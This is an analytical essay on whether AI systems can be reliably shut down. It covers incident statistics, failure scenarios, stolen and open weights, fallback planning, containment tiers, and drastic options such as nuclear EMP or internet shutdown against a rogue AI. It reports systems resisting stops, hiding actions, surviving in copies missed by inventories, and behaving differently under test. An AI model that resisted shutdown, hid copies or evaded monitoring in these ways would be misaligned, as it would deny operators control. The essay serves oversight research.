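A system can move from one case to another. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, proposes five warning levels for loss of control. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), one of the researchers behind the scale says the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. They can intervene at level 3, but by level 4 the system may be hiding its actions and working against the safety mechanisms, so intervention may fail. Another of the researchers expects control to be lost gradually, with the system behaving normally most of the time. An operator that waits for unmistakable evidence may therefore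 get it only after shutdown has become unreliable.

### A partial stop that looks complete

The four cases do not include a partial shutdown that everyone believes is complete. OpenAI was in this situation for six days in July, after it reported that the model family was shut down and before it found another checkpoint.

A shutdown that only appears to succeed can be worse than one that visibly fails. If the travel agency's manager knows that copies are still running, the payment firm keeps blocking refunds and staff keep searching. If the control screen falsely shows zero copies, the manager lifts the block and sends the staff home. When new false refunds appear, people may look for another cause, thinking they have ruled out the agent.

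The copies that survive also tend to be the hardest to find. They often survive because they are missing from the inventory, and any check based on that inventory will miss them too. Suppose nine out of ten of the agency's full stops are really complete. The screen then always shows zero, but it also shows zero after 80% of the incomplete stops. If the manager sees a zero, the probability that a copy is still running is:

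0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 8%

The probability that the stop was incomplete was 10% before the manager looked, and checking the screen barely changed it. If the manager instead checks the payment firm's log, and the log misses only a quarter of incomplete stops, a clean result lowers the probability to about 3%.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He set aside 80 incidents from the May 2026 version to develop his categories. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the remaining 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

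In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was over didn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez coded the incident as having no stop.

Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies or governments gave the order in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32 cases, or 13%.

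Perez also asked whether a stop would have been possible in the other 972 incidents, and found that it would have been in all of them, at least in principle. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, somebody would first have had to create the authority to stop the system (506 incidents) or the technology to do so (126). One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its errors and racial skew were well documented, but no institution had a procedure for suspending it.

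The balance between missing authority and missing technology is reversed for AI agents and for physical harm. Authority was the missing element in 83% to 92% of cases of informational, societal or economic harm, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm. Among systems that act over many steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Those 30 include 15 vehicles and eight robots but only six software agents, so the study provides very little evidence about systems like the booking agent.

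The 80% figure also doesn't estimate how often stops fail, because the database contains reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to be in it. In about 80% of incidents, the two models' labels matched on what had stopped the system, but they matched on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 cases with matching labels, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the labels in five.

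The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he acknowledges that reliable screening of such content isn't technically possible. Someone who gave more weight to this obstacle would classify many of these cases as technical gaps.

The snapshot includes only two cases of a system resisting a stop. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first corrections. The snapshot predates the July 2026 intrusion, so it provides little evidence about the newest agents.

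### Six ways a stop can fail

Perez also describes six scenarios, some hypothetical and some based on real events, in which a stop fails for different reasons.

| Scenario | Why the stop fails |
|---|---|
| An agent sells a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations | It comes too late, and reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete |
| An oven controlled by an agent overheats while only a child is present | The child has no account, and the oven has no button that anyone can press |
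| An agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants | The agent stops, but the water supply takes days to recover |
| A system gets around a safeguard and uses a dangerous capability | The system may resist, and evidence may become scarcer as the stakes rise |
| An assistant drifts from its task in small, reasonable steps | No single step justifies a stop |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach | The pilot doesn't use a stop that is available and mandatory |

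A more powerful switch would help little in most of these cases. The oven needs a simple button, and the investment agent needs a limit on how much it can sell without approval. The drifting assistant needs a monitor that looks at several steps together. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

The landing approach is the most discouraging example, because pilots are trained and have clear rules, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. OpenAI's rule for severe alerts similarly makes a pause the default.

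### Published and stolen weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can only ask others to stop their copies, and it may not know who has them. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them comply with a request to delete it, 100 people still have it, and any of them can make more copies.

Somebody who steals weights hides the copy, so the developer may not know there is one to shut down. The developer can still cancel its own credentials and change its own servers, but the thief can run the copy with a different harness and different accounts. Filters that run outside the model are not included in the weights, so a thief with the weights of Claude Fable 5, for example, would have the model without its filters.

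Courts and regulators can order a company to delete a model, but they can hardly verify that it has. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Perez explains that the regulator had to rely on the company's word because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise.

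*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, says that people can modify open models without anyone monitoring what they do. An early-warning system based on developers' own logs would miss these changes.

Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. Hugging Face could investigate the July intrusion quickly because it had an open-weight model on its own machines. But a developer can't recall weights once they are published, so any check that might lead it to withhold a model has to come before publication.

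### Services that people can't do without

Operators may also leave a working shutdown switch unused because people depend on the service so heavily that stopping it would do too much damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls the extreme form of this "slow capture". Even if no AI system resists, organisations can reach this point over years as they hand more work to AI systems, their staff lose the skills to do it, and oversight weakens.

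Shutting down an AI system remains practical if there is a fallback that works without it. A hospital's fallback might be printed appointment lists, telephone lines and staff who regularly practise booking by hand. A second AI service is a weaker fallback, because it may run on the same model or in the same data centre as the first. If both services use the same model and the government orders the developer to stop it, both will fail together.

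Suppose the travel agency's agent makes 4,000 bookings a day, and each of 20 employees can make 30 by hand. If the agent stops, the employees can still make 600 bookings a day, or 15% of the total, and the agency can reserve these for the most urgent customers. If the agency has already dismissed 15 of the 20 employees to save money, the remaining five can make 150, or less than 4%.

Losing the fallback also makes the agency slower to stop a dangerous agent. Suppose a day's delay would let a faulty agent do €100,000 of harm. A fully staffed agency loses €20,000 if it wrongly stops the agent for a day, so stopping is worthwhile if the alert is at least 17% likely to be real. With too few staff, the agency loses €100,000 from a wrongful stop, so stopping the same agent with the same switch is worthwhile only if the alert is at least 50% likely to be real.

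Fallbacks are expensive because a company pays for staff and equipment that it rarely uses. Competitors without them can charge less, so many companies will probably drop their fallbacks unless customers or regulators insist on them. The suspension of Fable in June 2026 lasted 19 days, but the model had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to rely on it. A suspension of the same length after three years of use would be much more disruptive.

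People also need fallbacks for damage that continues after an AI system is stopped. To show that his desalination scenario is not far-fetched, Perez notes that a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026. He proposes a second layer of law for stops that fail, with redundant channels for ordering a halt and measures to contain and repair harm. He compares it to adapting to climate change, which countries have to do even while they cut emissions. Jackson (2026) also argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy.

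### Plans for an emergency

Emergency planning for AI is recent, and its basic questions are still open. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asked what emergency plan would suit AI developers and the US government, and how people could respond to an emergency with "robust solutions rather than shallow, local patches". OpenAI's restart in early July 2026 was arguably such a patch, since the software store had been rebuilt but the model was unchanged.

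Somani and colleagues examined incidents in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. They recommend shared detection criteria, regular exercises, whistleblower protection, and fast, flexible containment measures. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but say these may not be enough, and that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

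*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Exercises like this can show whether the people involved know who decides, but not whether a technical stop would work.

Chinese officials have begun to fit AI into the country's general emergency system, which covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A guide issued by a national standards committee in September 2025 applies these phases to generative AI and sorts incidents into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safeguards for each threshold a model might cross. They say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in responding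 to them.

This proposal looks feasible because leading developers already publish such policies and the EU and California have adopted similar ideas. But it depends on reliable tests, and Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in a test than in use. A threshold also doesn't help once a model that seemed safe has gone wrong.

Gruetzemacher concentrates on what to do when detection or shutdown fails. He distinguishes accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial incidents, in which a system works against its operators. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset. For adversarial incidents, he recommends deliberate escalation, with each measure staying in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Three classes of containment apply to both.

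| Class | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating one system or shutting down one data centre | Little effect on critical infrastructure |
| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network | Significant restrictions on infrastructure |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of infrastructure such as power and production | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people |

Gruetzemacher thinks developers and governments could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, since stock exchanges and power grids already have them. Preparing for escalation would be politically difficult and would need national security authorisation. Class 1 measures also work only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and copies on consumer devices might not.

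Verification is the weakest part of the plan, and Gruetzemacher leaves it largely outside his framework. A Class 2 shutdown, one of the most drastic measures, would require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and he concedes that it may be impossible to reach that confidence quickly.

Gruetzemacher also separates containment from neutralisation. A contained system does no further damage but may still exist, for example as dormant copies on ordinary devices. If people lift the restrictions before removing it, it could start doing damage again. The temptation to lift them early would grow with every day that hospitals and shops went without a network. Stocks of food and medicine would reduce this pressure, and Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the damage from it to be manageable.

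### Last resorts

Leading models already run across several data centres, as Vox notes in an article on RAND's research, so unplugging a single computer would not stop one. If a rogue system copied itself widely, stopping it might mean shutting down much of the internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked whether the United States could do this or something equally drastic alone and at short notice.

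One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulses could cripple the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

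Shutting down the internet is hard because its designers built it to survive failures. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are based in the United States. Stopping those servers would cause most name lookups to fail after about a day, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Either approach would at best contain the AI system, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

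The third option is specialised AI that hunts the rogue system or competes with it for computing power. Vermeer considers this speculative, and such tools could themselves escape control.

He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together beforehand and concentrate on preventing such a situation. His analysis is preliminary and deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when the target is known. This suggests that ordinary shutdowns may still work, but an operator has to use them while it can still identify where the system is running.

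### "We could always turn it off"

People often feel comfortable deploying an AI system because they believe they could shut it down if something went wrong. That reasoning holds only if someone would notice the harm in time and be willing to order the shutdown, the shutdown would reach every copy, and the harm would then end or be repairable.

Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee any of this. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that the policies legitimize the algorithms by relying on a check that people can't perform. People lose focus when they watch a system that rarely needs intervention, and they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong.

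The conditions can also hold at deployment and fail later, for example if customers come to depend on the service, experienced staff leave, or someone copies the weights. An approval that relies on shutdown therefore needs an expiry date, with new drills and a new inventory before renewal.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a shutdown mechanism is worth having even if it sometimes fails. Most failures are ordinary, such as a wrong setting or a misunderstood instruction, and in these cases the system does nothing to prevent shutdown. Perez cites a test with realistic, harmless scenarios in which resistance to shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%.

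The reply is right about ordinary failures. Suppose an agent brings in €1 million a year and has a 5% chance each year of a serious fault that would cost €50 million if nobody stopped it. A stop works 75% of the time and limits the cost to €2 million. The expected annual loss is:

- without a stop: 0.05 × 50 = €2.5 million
- with the stop: 0.05 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 50) = €0.7 million

The imperfect stop makes the agent worth deploying. But if the fault would cost €500 million, the expected loss with the same stop is about €6.3 million, and deployment is no longer justified. The real loss would probably be higher, because a system that can do that much damage may also be better at hiding, spreading or resisting. The 75% comes mostly from experience with ordinary failures and may not apply to the worst ones. For irreparable harm, such as deaths, the possibility of stopping the system afterwards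 is an even weaker reason to deploy it.

When a stop is unreliable, operators have to rely more on other safeguards. Narrower permissions are the most dependable, because they limit harm even when nobody notices it. If the booking agent's credential allows at most €5,000 in refunds a day, nine undetected days can lead to at most €45,000 in refunds, whatever the agent's reason for issuing them. OWASP, an organisation that publishes a standard list of software risks, recommends giving AI applications only the permissions their task needs and requiring human approval for consequential actions. These limits also make the agent less useful, because it can do less without help.

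A developer that can't count on withdrawing a model also needs, before release, stronger evidence that the model is safe. Somani and colleagues recommend validated safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. The EU's code asks developers to define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached and to estimate when they will reach it, which gives the authorities time to prepare.

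If nobody is watching an AI system and nobody can intervene, safety depends largely on whether the system itself tends to stay within its task, report its mistakes and accept correction. Training can encourage these tendencies, but developers can't yet verify them well enough to justify relying on them alone, as an operator does when it gives an agent broad permissions without a dependable way to stop it.
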